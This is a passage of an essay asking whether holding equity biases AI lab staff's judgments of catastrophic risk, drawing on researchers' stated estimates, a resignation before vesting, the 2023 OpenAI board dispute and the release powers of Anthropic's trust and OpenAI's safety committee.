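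Both figures are higher than the median in the survey of AI researchers. If Amodei's shares had lowered his log-odds by 1.5, as in the earlier examples, his estimate without them would be about 60%. That is possible, but it would make him one of the most pessimistic people in the field. His shares seem more likely to have had a smaller effect on this belief, or none.

Carlsmith's figure is weaker evidence about the effect of equity, because he gave it before he started work at Anthropic, when he had no vested shares, and he had reached similar conclusions at Open Philanthropy. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and he later raised it to more than 10%. He also expected to be more worried about misaligned AI than the typical Anthropic employee.

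Statements like these are also a poor test because saying that AI in general might destroy the world costs a shareholder almost nothing. Investors bought Anthropic's shares after the company had warned them of catastrophic risks in its sales document. A risk judge has to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to release now, and that decision can cost a shareholder money. A person could sincerely put the general risk at 25% and still judge every model they review too leniently without noticing.

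The distortion could also come later, when people turn their beliefs into decisions. Carlsmith supports the right kind of global ban on building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. But he works at Anthropic, which is trying to build advanced AI, because he thinks the world is better off with the company in the race than without it. Karnofsky has said that if he ran a company and could not tell whether its model was dangerous, his decision would depend mainly on what a pause would accomplish, since other companies might follow or might dismiss it and carry on.

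Those may be the right questions, but they are even harder to answer than whether a model can help someone make a virus. A shareholder who admits that the danger is large can still conclude that stopping would do no good, and no experiment will show that she is wrong. Equity could distort her judgment most on this point, without changing her stated estimate of the danger. To detect this bias, an observer should ask both shareholders and non-shareholders how likely a catastrophe is and what a pause would achieve.

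But many people without shares also think that a pause by one company alone would achieve little, so money may not explain the answer.

### A resignation before vesting

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over the dangers of AI. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he had been there for four months, and his first shares would have vested after six. Axios does not give the size of his grant, but at Anthropic's average rate, six months of shares would have been worth about $400,000 when granted.

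He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation for Anthropic, which makes his warning harder to dismiss as advertising. He reached his conclusion when the money was still two months away, so the prospect of equity did not stop him from seeing danger or acting on it. Supporters of cash pay may see him as someone who left before the shares could influence him, but Thomas could just as well see him as an example of how little the shares matter.

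One resignation can't settle that. Coxon still held equity in his previous employer, OpenAI, so he could perhaps better afford to leave, but he also kept a stake in the industry he was warning about. If Engelmann and colleagues are right that people distort their beliefs mostly to avoid losses, leaving was easier before he owned any of his new employer's shares than it would have been a year later. But Axios notes that other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with vested shares. Resignations also don't reveal how many employees had the same doubts in their fourth month but stayed until their shares vested in the sixth.

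He also did not criticize a colleague for misjudging a model. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He thought the staff's fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped to justify pressing ahead. That bias, if it is one, is about what other people would do if Anthropic stopped.

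### Directors without shares against staff who had them

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three of the four directors who made the decision, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outsiders who held no equity under the company's rules at the time. The fourth was OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

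More than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned. They had a lot of money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Sutskever also signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the decision. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

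The dispute at OpenAI was about whether the directors could believe their chief executive. They were not judging a model, so the episode was not a controlled experiment in which people without shares chose safety and people with shares chose money. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. Trust and safety were not wholly separate, however, because Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

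The employees also had other reasons to sign. Many liked Altman, the board had explained itself badly, and it takes some courage to refuse when nearly all your colleagues have signed. No one can tell from the letter how many would have signed if their shares had been worthless.

Altman held no direct equity in OpenAI, as he had told the US Senate that May, but he pushed hardest for the company to grow. A policy of paying him in cash would not have changed his motive, whether that was ambition, belief in the technology or enjoyment of running the company.

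The episode is better evidence about power than about bias. Directors with no shares made an expensive decision, but employees and investors who did have shares got it reversed. If a company removes equity only from its risk judges, it may get more honest warnings, but those who still hold equity may overrule them.

### The trustees and the safety committee

Anthropic and OpenAI both give some authority to people with less to gain. At Anthropic, these people are the trustees, of whom there are meant to be five. The founders helped choose the first trustees, according to Stokel-Walker, so a trustee who has no equity may owe the position to founders whose equity is worth billions. The founders also keep 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, which lets them choose the three directors whom the trust does not appoint.

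It is not clear that the trustees could stop a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for the board to decide on releases. Tangermann (2026) says in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that the trust can technically delay or stop a release. But the article also quotes a critic who says the trust has no authority over daily decisions and a former employee who doubts it has "any meaningful power".

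Most of the trust's known decisions are appointments, such as those of Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings to the board. It could also have requested an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so when the report came out. The trustees may have thought that METR's earlier reviews were enough. But Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk in this report, and the trustees, who hold no shares, had not asked anyone outside to check it.

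OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group. The Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, it can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business. Its chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board. He is not on the company's board but can attend its meetings. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reports that the committee's three other members at the time also sat on the OpenAI board.

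Keeping Kolter off the company's board reduces his conflict of interest but does not remove it. The foundation owns 26% of the business, so it becomes poorer whenever OpenAI's value falls. Its directors are in much the same position as an Anthropic employee who has pledged her shares. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, it is hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

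In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee, who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He took the danger seriously long before he joined, and his appointment also shows how few people the two companies choose from.

Kolter has said that the committee can ask OpenAI to delay a model's release until the company takes particular precautions. When O'Brien asked whether the committee had ever done so, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. Researchers could compare members' votes with their financial interests, as they have for the FDA's advisers, if they had a record of both for each release the committee considered.
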